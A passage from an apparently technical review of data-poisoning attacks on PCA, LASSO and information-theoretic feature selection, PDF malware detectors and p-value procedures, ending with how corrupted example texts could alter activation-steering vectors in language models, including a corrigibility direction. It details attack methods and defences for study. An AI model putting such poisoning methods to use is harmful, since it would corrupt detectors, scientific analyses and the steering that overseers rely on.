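But an attacker may not need all of it. In the two-variable example, the attack only multiplies each record's values by 0.75 and 1.5. Someone who had estimated the two components from a similar dataset could apply this rule to each record without seeing the others. They would still need the ability to alter nearly every record, which is much harder to get than the ability to add a few.

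For ordinary PCA, the solution of Li and colleagues is exact, so no later attack can cause a larger rotation within the same budget. More recent work has changed the limits on the attacker or the algorithm. *Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) limits the change to each value to δ, rather than limiting the total change. Its guarantees are much stronger when the components depend on only a few variables. For example, changing each variable by 0.01 can move a record by 1 along a component that weights 10,000 variables equally, but by only 0.02 along one that weights four variables equally.

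*Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Non-Oblivious Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) studies PCA with components restricted to a few variables, when an attacker sees the data before perturbing it. It describes how the best component changes as the permitted perturbation grows.

*Subspace Recovery in Winsorized PCA* (Han, Kim and Jung, 2025) analyses the common practice of capping extreme values before running PCA. It shows that the estimated subspace approaches the true one as the number of records grows and the share of outliers shrinks. Capping limits how far a single record can pull a component, but this convergence guarantee does not cover an attacker who controls a fixed share of a growing dataset. Capping would also do little against small changes to every record, because none of the values has to be extreme.

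## Choosing the wrong keywords in PDF malware detection

Most of the attacks described so far rotated a subspace, but poisoned data can also make feature selection keep the wrong variables. Xiao and colleagues tested this in 2015 on detectors of malicious PDF files, and papers from 2023 and 2026 still discuss their attack.

### A detector that counts keywords

PDF files can contain scripts, Flash animations and even executable code, which makes them useful for spreading malware. Keywords in the file specify the type of each embedded item. Some detectors count these keywords and ignore the content itself.

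Xiao and colleagues collected 5,993 malicious files from the Contagio dataset and 5,951 harmless ones from the web. They extracted 114 keywords from the first 1,000 files in chronological order. Each feature is the number of times one keyword appears in a file, capped at 20 and divided by 20. The cap did not affect accuracy on clean data, but it limits how far a poisoned file can lie from the rest, even if an attacker repeats one keyword thousands of times.

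From the remaining files, they drew five random training sets of 300 files and five test sets of 5,000. In practice, an attacker might get files into a training set through an online detector that learns from user feedback, or through a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable machine that collects malware. If the defender labels the files with antivirus software, the attacker must also make sure the software gives each file the intended label.

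### Three penalties

The detector gives each file a score, f(x) = w·x + b, and classifies the file by the score's sign. To choose the weights w and the intercept b, LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net all minimise the LASSO objective from earlier, each with its own penalty Ω:

average of ½(f(x) − y)² + αΩ(w),

where y is the label, +1 or −1, and α again sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows what each method charges for two ways of weighting a pair of nearly identical keywords.

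| Method | Penalty Ω(w) | One weight of 0.6 | Two weights of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | sum of \|w\| | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ridge regression | ½ · sum of w² | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Elastic net, equal parts | half of each | 0.39 | 0.345 |

Unlike LASSO, ridge regression rarely sets a weight to exactly zero. An analyst can get a fixed number of features from any of the methods by keeping those with the largest absolute weights. Xiao and colleagues did this when they compared feature sets, and they tuned α for each method.

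### How the attacker finds the poison

The attacker fixes the label of each poisoned file and looks for the keyword counts that do the most damage. The measure of damage, W, is the quantity that the detector itself tries to minimise, computed on the attacker's copy of the clean data:

W = average over clean files of ½(f(x) − y)² + αΩ(w).

The detector trains on the poisoned files, but the average in W excludes them, so they affect W only through the weights. To improve a poisoned file x_c, the attacker needs to know how changing its keyword counts would change the weights.

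The answer comes from two conditions that hold whenever the detector has finished training. Let e = f(x) − y be the prediction error on a training file and r the slope of the penalty. Then

average of e·x + α·r = 0 and average of e = 0.

For LASSO, r is +1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. At a weight of zero, r can take any value in between, which would leave the attacker with many possible directions to try. The first condition removes this ambiguity because it determines r from the errors.

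When x_c moves slightly, retraining moves the weights so that both conditions still hold. Xiao and colleagues therefore differentiate the conditions with respect to x_c and set the results to zero. This gives a linear system for the changes in w and b. Eliminating b simplifies it to

(Σ + αV) · ∂w/∂x_c = −(1/n) · [(x_c − μ)wᵀ + e_c·I].

Here n is the number of training files including the poison, μ is their mean, Σ is their covariance matrix, e_c is the error on the poisoned file, and I is the identity matrix. V is zero for LASSO, I for ridge regression, and ½I for an elastic net that weights the LASSO and ridge penalties equally. For LASSO, the system is exact only for the features that the model currently keeps, since the weight of a dropped feature normally stays at zero when the poisoned file changes slightly.

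Suppose a detector uses one keyword with a variance of 0.01 and a weight of 1, and trains on 300 files with an average label of 0. A poisoned file labelled −1 lies 0.5 above the mean, so its score is 0.5 and its error is 1.5. The term in square brackets is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Under LASSO, the weight changes at a rate of −2/(300·0.01) = −0.67. One more occurrence of the keyword adds 0.05 on the scaled axis, so it lowers the weight by about 0.033. Under ridge regression with α = 0.1, the denominator is 300·0.11, so the same change lowers the weight by only 0.003.

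The attack repeats the following steps:

1. Train the detector on the attacker's clean files and the current poisoned files.
2. Solve the linear system for one poisoned file.
3. Combine the result with the errors on the clean files to find the direction in which W rises fastest.
4. Move the file in that direction, keep its features between 0 and 1, and search for a suitable step size.
5. Do the same for the other poisoned files, and go through all of them again until W stops rising.

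Keyword counts are whole numbers, so the attacker cannot change a real file exactly in the calculated direction. For such data, the paper's attack tries changing promising features one at a time and keeps the change that raises W most. The attacker also revisits every file, so they can adjust earlier files after adding later ones. The search can still stop at a local maximum, so a better attack may exist.

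### Errors on the test files

Adding 75 poisoned files, or 20 per cent of the enlarged training set, raised LASSO's error rate from about 2 to 20 per cent, which is from about 100 to 1,000 mistakes on 5,000 test files. The elastic net and ridge regression did slightly better.

Xiao and colleagues also tried a much simpler attack, which copies random training files and reverses their labels. It did far less damage, so wrong labels alone do not explain the result.

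The researchers then gave the attacker a different sample of 300 files from the same source instead of the real training set. The attack worked about as well, so keeping the training files secret would have done little to stop an attacker who could collect similar ones.

### Kuncheva's stability index

To find out whether the poison also changed the selected features, Xiao and colleagues used an index that Ludmila Kuncheva introduced in 2007. It compares two sets of k features, chosen from p, that have r features in common:

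(r·p − k²) / (k(p − k)).

Two random sets share k²/p features on average. The index is the overlap in excess of this number, divided by the largest possible excess. Identical sets score 1 and random ones score about 0.

Two random sets of 30 keywords, each drawn from the same 114, share 900/114 = 7.9 keywords on average. An overlap of 20 gives a value of (20·114 − 900)/(30·84) = 1,380/2,520 = 0.55, and an overlap of 8 gives 12/2,520, or almost zero. Two random sets usually share between 4 and 12 keywords, so values from about −0.18 to 0.19 are compatible with random selection.

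Xiao and colleagues compared the top 30 and top 50 keywords before and after poisoning. The index fell quickly towards zero, especially for LASSO and the elastic net. They made LASSO's choices almost random with less than 5 per cent poison, which means at most 15 files added to the original 300. The tenfold rise in the error rate took 75 added files.

An index near zero shows that the poison disrupted the selection, but not that an attacker could make the detector choose particular keywords, such as ones that are easy to fake later. They describe such an attack but tested only the one that maximises W, so the experiment does not establish their conclusion that an attacker can almost arbitrarily control feature selection.

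### Why ridge regression held up better

Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge regression was more robust because it keeps more features and spreads the weights more evenly, so each training file has less influence. The linear system is consistent with this. Ridge regression, unlike LASSO, adds α to the variance along every direction, which limits how far the weights can move where the data vary little.

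They also offer an explanation in terms of bias and variance. Variance is how much a model changes from one random training sample to another, and bias is the systematic error that remains however many samples one averages over. LASSO uses fewer features, which reduces variance but adds some bias. This helps against random noise, but poison pushes every fit in the same direction, so it adds bias, which sparsity does not reduce.

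This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment did not separate bias from variance. The researchers list doing so as future work. LASSO may also be weak partly because it is sensitive to small changes of any kind, as with the copied variables earlier.

### How much depends on the small sample

The training sets had only 2.6 files per keyword, so the selection may have been unstable even without poison. Xiao and colleagues averaged the index over pairs of clean and poisoned sets. If the two sets in a pair come from different training samples, the difference between the samples lowers the index even with no poison. The fair measure of the attack is therefore how far the index falls from its value at zero poison, not its distance from 1.

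The study reports how random label flips affected the error rate, but not how they affected feature selection. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much 15 randomly mislabeled files would have disturbed the selection.

A rough calculation suggests that sampling noise is not the main cause. Suppose a keyword is unrelated to the label and appears once per file on average, with a standard deviation of two occurrences, or 0.05 and 0.1 on the scaled axis. In 300 clean files with equal numbers of each label, sampling noise typically moves the measured covariance between keyword and label away from zero by about 0.1/√300 ≈ 0.006. If 5 per cent of the files are poisoned, with the keyword at its cap and a label of −1, they shift the covariance by about 0.05·0.95·0.95 ≈ 0.045, nearly eight times as much.

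With 5,000 files, the noise falls to 0.0014, but a 5 per cent share of poisoned files still moves the covariance by 0.045. More data therefore make the clean selection more stable without weakening an attacker who controls a fixed share of the files. More data do weaken an attacker who can add only a fixed number of files, since 15 poisoned files among 5,000 move the covariance by 0.003, about twice the noise.

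In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) measured the index on larger training sets of 5,000 images. They used logistic regression, which predicts the probability of each class, to tell apart two handwritten digits, two kinds of clothing, or photos of aeroplanes and frogs. The index again fell on all three datasets as the share of poisoned data grew.

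This makes it unlikely that the original result was peculiar to the 300 PDF files. But the images have 784 or 3,072 features, so there were still only 6.4 or 1.6 records per feature. The smallest share of poison was 7 per cent, so the test cannot confirm that less than 5 per cent is enough.

A low index also matters less for images, because neighbouring pixels often contain similar information and a model can replace one with another with little loss of accuracy. The index counts such a replacement as a complete mismatch. In the PDF experiment, the error rate rose as well, so at least some of the changes there were harmful.

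### Adjusting the penalty to the poison

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that the 2015 results were too pessimistic because the penalty strength α stayed the same however much poison the attacker added. A defender who notices poor results might increase α. In the one-keyword example, raising α from 0.1 to 1 under ridge regression reduces the weight's response to the poison by a factor of about nine.

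The defender chooses the α that gives the lowest error on a small set of trusted records (500 or 1,000 in the tests). The attacker knows these records but cannot change them, and designs the poison to make that lowest error as high as possible.

Without a penalty, or with one tuned on clean data, the error rate rose sharply under attack. A very large penalty limited the damage but made the model less accurate when there was no attack. Choosing α on the trusted records avoided most of this trade-off. The chosen α rose with the share of poisoned data and then levelled off.

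The LASSO and ridge penalties reduced the error by similar amounts in this setting, which weakens the case that sparsity itself is the problem. But the ridge penalty kept the selected features more stable when α was large, as in the PDF experiment.

The defence protected accuracy better than the selection of features. With α chosen on the trusted records, the index usually lay between its value with no penalty and its value with a very large penalty. An analyst who only wants good predictions might accept this, but it would still mislead someone who reads the selected features as an explanation, for instance to learn which keywords are typical of malware.

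A larger trusted set did not always help, because it also gave this very well-informed attacker more data. The defence also fails if the trusted records are not clean. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests the model on parts of the training set, offers no such protection because every part contains poison.

### Stronger attacks on more datasets

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, attacked logistic regression with a ridge penalty on eight datasets. Their attacker also fixes the labels, half in each class, and chooses the features. But it maximises only the prediction loss on the clean training data. W also increases with the size of the weights, and larger weights do not necessarily mean more errors.

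They trained on 30 per cent of each dataset and tested on the rest. The table gives the average fall in accuracy for seven datasets, sorted by the number of training records per feature. The amount of poison is a percentage of the clean training records, so 20 per cent corresponds to a contamination fraction of 16.7 per cent.

| Task | Records per feature | Fall with 5% poison | Fall with 20% poison |
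|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit banknotes | 103 | 13.2 points | 28.7 points |
| Choice of juice brand | 32 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Spam | 24 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Breast cancer | 23 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| University type | 14 | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Forensic glass | 7 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Radar signals | 3 | 2.7 | 9.9 |

On the eighth, where the task is to predict whether the stock market will rise or fall, the clean model was right only 51 per cent of the time, so there was little accuracy to lose.

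Having many records per feature did not guarantee safety. The banknote data had about 100 records for each of its four features, yet 21 poisoned records lowered accuracy by 13 points. Accuracy on the radar data, which had only three records per feature, fell by less than 3 points. Costa and colleagues did not measure which features the models relied on, so these results concern only accuracy. They also kept the penalty strength fixed for the total loss, which makes the penalty weaker per record in larger datasets and may explain some of the differences.

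Accuracy can understate the effect of an attack. The spam filter's accuracy hardly fell further once poisoning reached 5 per cent, but the prediction loss, which the attacker was trying to increase, kept rising. From 10 per cent onwards, a score that accounts for correct and incorrect predictions in both classes was close to zero, so the filter was doing little better than guessing.

On every dataset except spam, searching for an attack took less than a second on average, including all five random starting points. Like the 2015 attack, the search can miss the worst case, so Costa and colleagues also calculated upper limits on the loss that any attack could cause. Depending on the dataset and the amount of poison, the limit was 4 to 72 per cent above the loss from the best attack they found. None of their 128 runs proved within an hour that an attack was the worst possible. The measured damage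 is therefore a lower limit on the worst case, and a defender cannot assume that an attack will do no more.

### Poison that looks ordinary

An attacker who only maximises damage often produces extreme records that a defender can remove. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2023) addresses this problem for models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Its attacker maximises a weighted difference between damage and the risk of detection.

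The calculated risk is lowest when the poisoned records lie about one standard deviation of the ordinary prediction errors above or below the clean regression line, where many genuine records also lie. Each poisoned record does less damage at that distance, but the attacker can compensate by adding more.

The researchers tested three existing defences on four datasets. Against the stealthiest attacks, most made predictions worse than they were with no defence. One of the three, TRIM, drops the records with the largest errors, much like the trimmed regression in the previous section. If the poisoned records have already pulled the fitted line towards them, genuine records can have the largest errors, and TRIM removes those instead.

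Part of this failure comes from the test settings. The researchers set the defences that remove records to reject 40 per cent of the data because the attacks went up to 45 per cent poison. At that setting, the defences have to discard many genuine records when there is much less poison. A defender rarely knows the right percentage, but one who expected little poison would choose a lower one. Even in a synthetic example where TRIM knew the exact number of poisoned records, it began to miss some at around 24 per cent poison.

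Their own defence, BayesClean, does not need this number. It fits a regression that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and removes records that lie too far from their predicted values given that uncertainty. Poison that is inconsistent with the genuine data increases the estimated uncertainty, so the defence allows larger deviations instead of removing a fixed share of records. It outperformed most of the other defences when more than about 20 to 30 per cent of the records were poisoned. With less poison and an attacker who ignored detection, it was only competitive with them.

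An older method called DUTI also did well on three of the four datasets. It looks for training records that conflict with a small trusted set, which the adjustable penalty also requires. The operator of a PDF detector could build such a set by having analysts check a few hundred files by hand, but would have to replace it as malware changes.

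## Attacking feature selection with more or less knowledge

The attack on PDF detectors worked without the real training files, but some attacks on LASSO depend heavily on seeing the real data. Researchers have also poisoned filters and made LASSO keep or drop features of their choice.

### How much it helps to see the dataset

Deng, Garg and colleagues compare two attackers in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*. Both know the selection algorithm and the distribution the data come from, and both may inject k records. The data-aware attacker sees the dataset before choosing these records, while the data-oblivious attacker does not. An attacker wins if the injected records change the set of features that LASSO selects.

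They prove that the two attackers' chances of winning can differ by almost any amount. For any k and any probabilities p₁ < p₂, there is a selection problem in which LASSO very probably finds the correct features in clean data, no oblivious attacker wins with probability above p₁, and a data-aware attacker wins with probability at least p₂. For example, p₁ could be 1 per cent and p₂ 99 per cent.

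The proof uses a large number of random, irrelevant features. LASSO in effect multiplies a feature's value in each record by that record's prediction error, adds up the products, and drops the feature if the absolute value of the sum is below the penalty strength λ. An irrelevant feature's sum is zero on average, but among very many such features, one may have a sum close to λ by chance. Deng and colleagues call such a feature unstable.

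An attacker can push a feature's total over the limit by adding records in which that feature is 1, all the others are 0 and the outcome is 1. As long as LASSO ignores the feature, it predicts 0 for these records, so each has an error of 1 and raises the total by 1. If the total is negative, the attacker uses an outcome of −1 instead.

Suppose there are 300 records, λ is 110, and the totals of 500,000 irrelevant features have a standard deviation of 20. The largest total is then usually about 95, so 15 poisoned records are enough to bring that feature to λ. A feature picked at random typically has a total of about 13 and needs nearly 100. A data-aware attacker can calculate all the totals and pick the feature with the largest. An oblivious attacker who knows the distribution can only guess which feature that is, because every irrelevant feature is equally likely to have the largest total.

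The oblivious attacker cannot target all the features at once, because the absolute feature values in each poisoned record can add up to at most 1. The result depends on this limit. If a record could have a value of 1 for every irrelevant feature, a few records would push all these features towards λ together, and the attacker would have a good chance of pushing the unstable one past λ without knowing which one it was.

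In tests on 300 simulated records with 500,000 features, attackers saw anything from none to all of the records and targeted the feature that looked most unstable in the part they had seen. Those who had seen nothing needed significantly more poisoned records on average than those who had seen everything. The pattern was similar in gene data from 187 smokers, with 19,993 features, where attackers who saw even half of the records could not identify the most unstable feature. Partial knowledge helped attackers more in images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy.

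LASSO can also withstand a data-aware attacker if the dataset is large enough. An earlier guarantee that the paper cites requires the number of genuine records to grow with s·log d + s⁴k², where s is the number of relevant features, d the total number of features, and k the number of poisoned records. Once the second term dominates, doubling the number of poisoned records requires four times as many genuine ones, so the guarantee tolerates a smaller proportion of poisoned records as the dataset grows.

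### Why substitute files were enough for the PDF attack

An attacker with substitute files is oblivious by the theorem's definition, yet Xiao and colleagues found that such an attacker did almost as much damage as one with the real training files. The two results are compatible because they concern attackers with different goals and budgets.

An attacker who wants to add one feature with as few records as possible has to exploit chance patterns in the specific dataset. Xiao's attacker wanted to increase the detector's loss and could rely on patterns found in any sample of PDF files. The budget was also large compared with the noise, as calculated earlier for a single keyword. In the LASSO example, an attacker with 200 records could likewise add almost any irrelevant feature without seeing the data.

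The number of features matters too. With 114 irrelevant features instead of 500,000, the largest total in the example would usually be about 52. The best target would then need 58 records, so its advantage over a random target would be much smaller.

Deng and colleagues suggest that their result gives organisations a security reason to keep training data private, for instance with cryptographic methods that let several parties train a model without sharing their records. This protection is most useful when there are many features and an attacker can add only a few records.

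The same paper also compares how much the two attackers can increase prediction errors. For a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line, a data-aware attacker who adds a share ε of poison can raise the error rate by an amount proportional to ε, while an oblivious attacker can raise it by at most an amount proportional to ε². But this oblivious attacker also does not know where the true line lies, so the comparison does not isolate the advantage of seeing the records.

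### Altering records to choose the features

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, Li, Lai and Cui (2020) consider an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can change any outcome or feature value within a budget. The attacker picks some features to suppress and others to promote, and tries to keep the other features' weights unchanged so that the attack is harder to notice.

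This is a two-level problem. At the upper level, the attacker chooses the changes that minimise

Σ w² over suppressed features − Σ w² over promoted features + μ·Σ (w − w⁰)² over the rest,

where w⁰ is a feature's original weight and μ sets how strongly the attacker protects the other weights. At the lower level, LASSO computes the weights w from the altered data. The attacker therefore needs to know how each change to the data would affect LASSO's answer.

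The difficulty, as in the PDF attack, is the sharp corner of the penalty |w| at zero. Li and colleagues replace each |w| with a new variable u and require

−u ≤ w ≤ u.

LASSO then minimises the total squared error plus λ times the sum of the u's. At the minimum each u equals |w|, so the solution is the same, but two straight boundaries, w = u and w = −u, have replaced the corner in |w|. Adding the term −(1/t)·log(u² − w²) for each feature keeps the solution away from these boundaries, because the term becomes infinite as w approaches u or −u. The problem is now smooth, and its solution approaches LASSO's as t grows.

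If X is the table of features and y the list of outcomes, the weights respond to a change in the outcomes at the rate

∂w/∂y = (XᵀX + D)⁻¹Xᵀ.

D is a diagonal matrix with the entry 1/[t(u² + w²)] for each feature. For a feature with a large weight, this entry is small, so the weight responds much as it would in ordinary regression. For a feature with a weight of zero, the entry is λ²t/4. Suppose λ is 2 and the squared values of such a feature add up to 100. With t = 100, the entry is also 100 and the weight responds at half the ordinary rate. With t = 10,000, it responds at about 1 per cent of that rate. With a moderate t, the attacker can therefore work out how to bring in a feature that LASSO currently drops, whereas the linear system from the PDF attack covers only the features that LASSO keeps.

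The attack solves the smoothed problem, moves the data in the direction that improves the attacker's objective fastest, brings the changes back within the budget, and repeats.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on synthetic data with 30 records and 50 features, only ten of which affected the outcome. They chose one feature at random to suppress and another to promote. They changed only the outcomes, with a limit of 5 on the square root of the sum of squared changes. The attack succeeded on both features and left the other weights almost unchanged. The limit allows a typical change of 0.9 per outcome, which is more than a quarter of the outcomes' standard deviation of about 3.2. The attacker also had plenty of freedom because there were more features than records.

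The researchers then used LASSO to predict octane ratings from the gasoline data in their study of subspace attacks. They altered both features and outcomes to suppress two important wavelengths and keep two others unchanged. LASSO also selected two wavelengths that it had not selected before the attack. R² fell from 0.979 to 0.694 on the test set, which again had only 12 samples.

### Attacks on whole groups of features

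Group LASSO keeps or drops features in groups. Its penalty adds up the lengths of the groups' weight vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The length also has a sharp corner at zero. Li and colleagues remove this corner in the same way, by introducing a variable for each group that must be at least as large as the length of that group's weight vector.

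They tested this on a row of 30 sensors that locate signal sources among 50 possible directions. Each direction has two weights, which form a group. By altering the sensor readings, they hid one of four real sources and created a false one. They argue that the changes look like ordinary noise. However, the attack could change a reading by up to 1.5, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so an operator who knew the noise level might notice changes near that limit.

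In another test, sparse group LASSO, which also drops single features within groups, predicted temperatures in Brazil from measurements at 403 ocean locations. The attack suppressed the most important location, just off the Brazilian coast, and promoted another. R² on 120 months of test data fell from 0.55 to 0.37. The altered model would also have misled a climate researcher about which part of the ocean matters.

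### Selection by mutual information

Many filters rank features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For a feature F and a label Y, it is

I(F; Y) = H(F) + H(Y) − H(F, Y),

where the entropy H = −Σ p·log₂ p adds up over all the possible values, or pairs of values, with probabilities p. If F and Y are independent, the mutual information is zero. If F determines a label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, it is one bit.

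To avoid redundant features, the minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance rule (mRMR) subtracts a candidate's average overlap with the set S of features already selected:

score(F) = I(F; Y) − (1/|S|)·Σ I(F; G), summed over the features G in S.

The rule first selects the feature with the most information about the label, and then repeatedly adds the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose 100 records have equal numbers of each label. Feature A matches the label in 80 records and feature B in 75, with errors spread equally over both labels. Their mutual information with the label is 0.28 and 0.19 bits, so A ranks first. An attacker adds six records, three with each label, in which B matches the label and A does not. A now matches the label in 80 of 106 records and B in 81, so their mutual information is 0.20 and 0.21 bits and B ranks first. The six records are 5.7 per cent of the data, and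 none of them looks odd, since A was already wrong in 20 genuine records.

This swap alone does no harm if the analyst keeps both features, but it changes the scores of later candidates. Suppose feature C has 0.15 bits of information about the label and shares 0.02 bits with A and 0.12 with B. Its score as the second choice is 0.13 after A but 0.03 after B, ignoring the small effect of the six records on C itself. The attacker can therefore make the rule drop C without targeting it.

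### Poisoning seven selection methods

*Data Poisoning Attacks against MRMR* (Liu and Ditzler, 2019) describes an attack on this rule. *Data poisoning against information-theoretic feature selection* (Liu and Ditzler, 2021) presents a more general attack that exploits the first selection, as in the example. The attack chooses a "fake best" feature and calculates how many records to add with each combination of values for the fake feature, the real best feature and the label. It starts with a single record and increases the number until the fake feature has more information about the label than the real one. It takes the values of all the other features from randomly chosen genuine records.

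They tested it on 16 datasets with between 13 and 2,000 features, and on seven selection methods that choose the same first feature but score later candidates differently. Each method kept 15 per cent of the features. On five of the datasets, the stability index from the PDF study fell to about 0.2 in the worst cases.

The table gives results for mRMR on six datasets. The error rates are for a decision tree that uses the selected features, and the shares of poison are calculated from the size of each dataset.

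| Dataset | Features | Records | Injected | Contamination fraction | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 36 | 4,827 | 381 | 7% | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| Heart scans | 22 | 201 | 19 | 9% | 20.9% | 23.1% |
| Congressional votes | 16 | 435 | 126 | 22% | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Wine | 13 | 134 | 54 | 29% | 10.5% | 24.8% |
| DNA splice sites | 60 | 2,382 | 1,888 | 44% | 5.1% | 16.8% |
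| Colon cancer | 2,000 | 47 | 40 | 46% | 17.1% | 21.3% |

The errors rose significantly across the 16 datasets for all seven methods, although with another classifier they stayed the same or fell in a few cases. These results favour the attacker, because Liu and Ditzler tried many fake features and reported the errors for the one that changed the selection most.

The attack often needs many poisoned records, partly because, for at least one of the two features, it uses only values that already occur with the same label in genuine records. On four datasets, a simpler search without this restriction needed fewer records, but those records might be easier to spot. An operator could still notice that the dataset had almost doubled in size or that its best feature had suddenly become less informative, even if each poisoned record is indistinguishable from genuine ones, as Liu and Ditzler claim.

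The attack also assumes that selection starts with the single best feature. A method that starts with all the features and removes them one by one would require a different attack. Gupta, Golota and Ditzler found that a different, gradient-based kind of poisoning made the filter mRMR and two related methods much less stable on five datasets.

### Control over the data and harm to the model

The three attacks differ in what the attacker can do and in the damage that the researchers measured:

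| Attack | Attacker's control | Attacker's knowledge | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Adds a few records of limited size | The distribution, with or without the dataset | An irrelevant feature enters LASSO |
| Li and colleagues | Alters any outcome or feature value within a budget | The whole dataset | Chosen features enter or leave; R² falls from 0.979 to 0.694 on octane data |
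| Liu and Ditzler | Adds 7 to 46 per cent of the records, for mRMR | The training data | The first choice changes; decision-tree errors rise by 0.3 to 14 percentage points |

Making LASSO select an irrelevant feature may hardly affect its predictions. If the attacker in the earlier example adds 20 records instead of the necessary 15, the feature's total exceeds λ by 5. With features of variance 1, its weight is then only about 5/320, or 0.016. The harm is greater for someone who interprets the selected features. Deng and colleagues describe a drug company that wants an irrelevant factor to appear to contribute to a disease so it can advertise a medicine.

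Suppressing a useful feature can damage predictions more, but only if the remaining features do not contain the same information. Such overlap between features may be why the error on the satellite images barely rose even though the selection changed.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Analysts who test thousands of features, such as genes, often select them by their p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the feature has no effect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts N p-values and finds the largest i for which the ith smallest is at most i·q/N. It selects the features with the i smallest p-values, which keeps the expected share of false selections to at most q if the tests are independent.

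*On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) shows that changing one p-value can break this guarantee. Suppose there are ten features, q is 10 per cent, and the four smallest p-values are 0.015, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.045. Each is just above its limit, and the other six are large, so the procedure selects nothing. If an attacker lowers one of the large values to 0.001, the four original small values each move one place along the ranking and fall below their new, higher limits. The procedure now selects five features. Even if the original four are genuine, one in five is false, which is twice the permitted share.

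In general, their attack raises the expected share of false selections by the average of c/R, where c is the number of changed p-values and R is the new number of selections. Changing one p-value adds 20 percentage points if the procedure selects five features after the attack, but half a point if it selects 200. An attacker who does not know which features are irrelevant does almost as well, because most features usually are irrelevant. This attacker still sees the p-values, so the result does not contradict the theorem about oblivious attackers.

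Recent defences mostly address weaker or different threats. *Robust transfer regression with corrupted labels* (2025) simulated 100 records with 400 features, of which 12 were relevant. LASSO stopped working once some outcomes were corrupt, while the proposed method kept working at high levels of corruption. But the corruption was random, and an attacker could choose more harmful values.

*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) considers classifiers that add up weighted binary features. Its method for finding the influential features works when an attacker replaces a bounded share of the records, but the guarantee for this step assumes oblivious contamination.

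*RobustLDS* (2026) reviews regression methods with guarantees against adversarial corruption. One combines LASSO's penalty with the Huber function, which limits the influence of large errors by growing more slowly than the square. It protects less against records with errors of ordinary size, such as those in the LASSO example.

In *Adversarial LassoNet*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a feature-selecting neural network on both the original records and slightly altered copies. They alter each copy in the direction that increases the prediction error fastest, which discourages the network from relying on fragile features. On coloured images of digits, the selected features were 6.3 per cent more reproducible. On a lung cancer dataset, accuracy rose by 5.3 per cent, but a test set has only about 17 samples, so this is roughly one more correct prediction. They tested small changes and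 misleading correlations, but not injected poison.

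## Corrupted data behind steering directions in language models

Poisoned feature selection changes which inputs a model uses. In activation steering, poisoned data can change how a trained language model behaves while its weights stay the same. The user computes a direction from example texts and adds it to the model's internal activations, so anyone who can alter the texts can alter the direction.

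### How steering works

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, it represents each token by a list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers, so we can treat it as a record with 4,096 variables.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, computed directions from multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They ran the model on each question twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour they wanted and once with the opposite answer. They recorded the activations at the answer letter and subtracted one list from the other. The two texts differ only in that letter, so most of what they have in common cancels out. The steering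 vector is the average difference over many questions.

While the model writes a reply, the software adds this vector to the activations at the same layer, multiplied by a chosen strength. A negative strength discourages the behaviour, and too much strength makes the text worse. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding a vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept changes, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 57 to 83 per cent, while subtracting it lowered the probability to 45 per cent.

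We can also use a direction to measure how strongly the behaviour is present in a new text, by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the vector and adding up the products.

### Means and principal components

The most common steering vector is the mean difference in activations between the positive and negative texts in a set of pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that no other single vector moves the negative examples to their positive partners with a smaller average squared error. As with PCA, squaring the errors makes the mean sensitive to outliers.

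Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, usually take the first principal component of the differences instead. PCA normally begins by subtracting the mean, but here the mean carries the signal. For behaviours such as honesty, they therefore reverse the sign of every other difference, which brings the mean close to zero. The covariance matrix is then approximately

(1/n)·Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ = C + mmᵀ,

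where C is the covariance matrix of the original differences. The second term adds the squared length of m to the variance along m. If this is large compared with the variances in C, the first component lies close to m. A principal component has no sign, so the researchers use labels to decide which end stands for the behaviour. They also scale each difference to length 1 before running PCA.

The steering software described in *EasySteer* (2025) offers two versions of PCA for paired examples. One subtracts the midpoint of each pair, which leaves d/2 and −d/2, where d is the difference between the two examples, and gives the same component as reversing signs. The other applies PCA to the differences directly. If the program subtracts the mean difference, only the covariance C remains, and the signal in the mean is lost.

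This may partly explain why PCA did badly in the tests by Im and Li. On seven behaviours with clean data, the model chose the desired answer 75 per cent of the time on average when steered with the mean, but only 53 per cent with the principal component of the differences, which is close to guessing between two answers. The ranking depends on the version of PCA, however. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested two versions on Qwen3-8B with varied concepts. The mean scored 0.41 out of 2, a component based on the difference from the negative examples scored 0.33, and components of the positive examples alone scored 0.49.

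### A two-dimensional example

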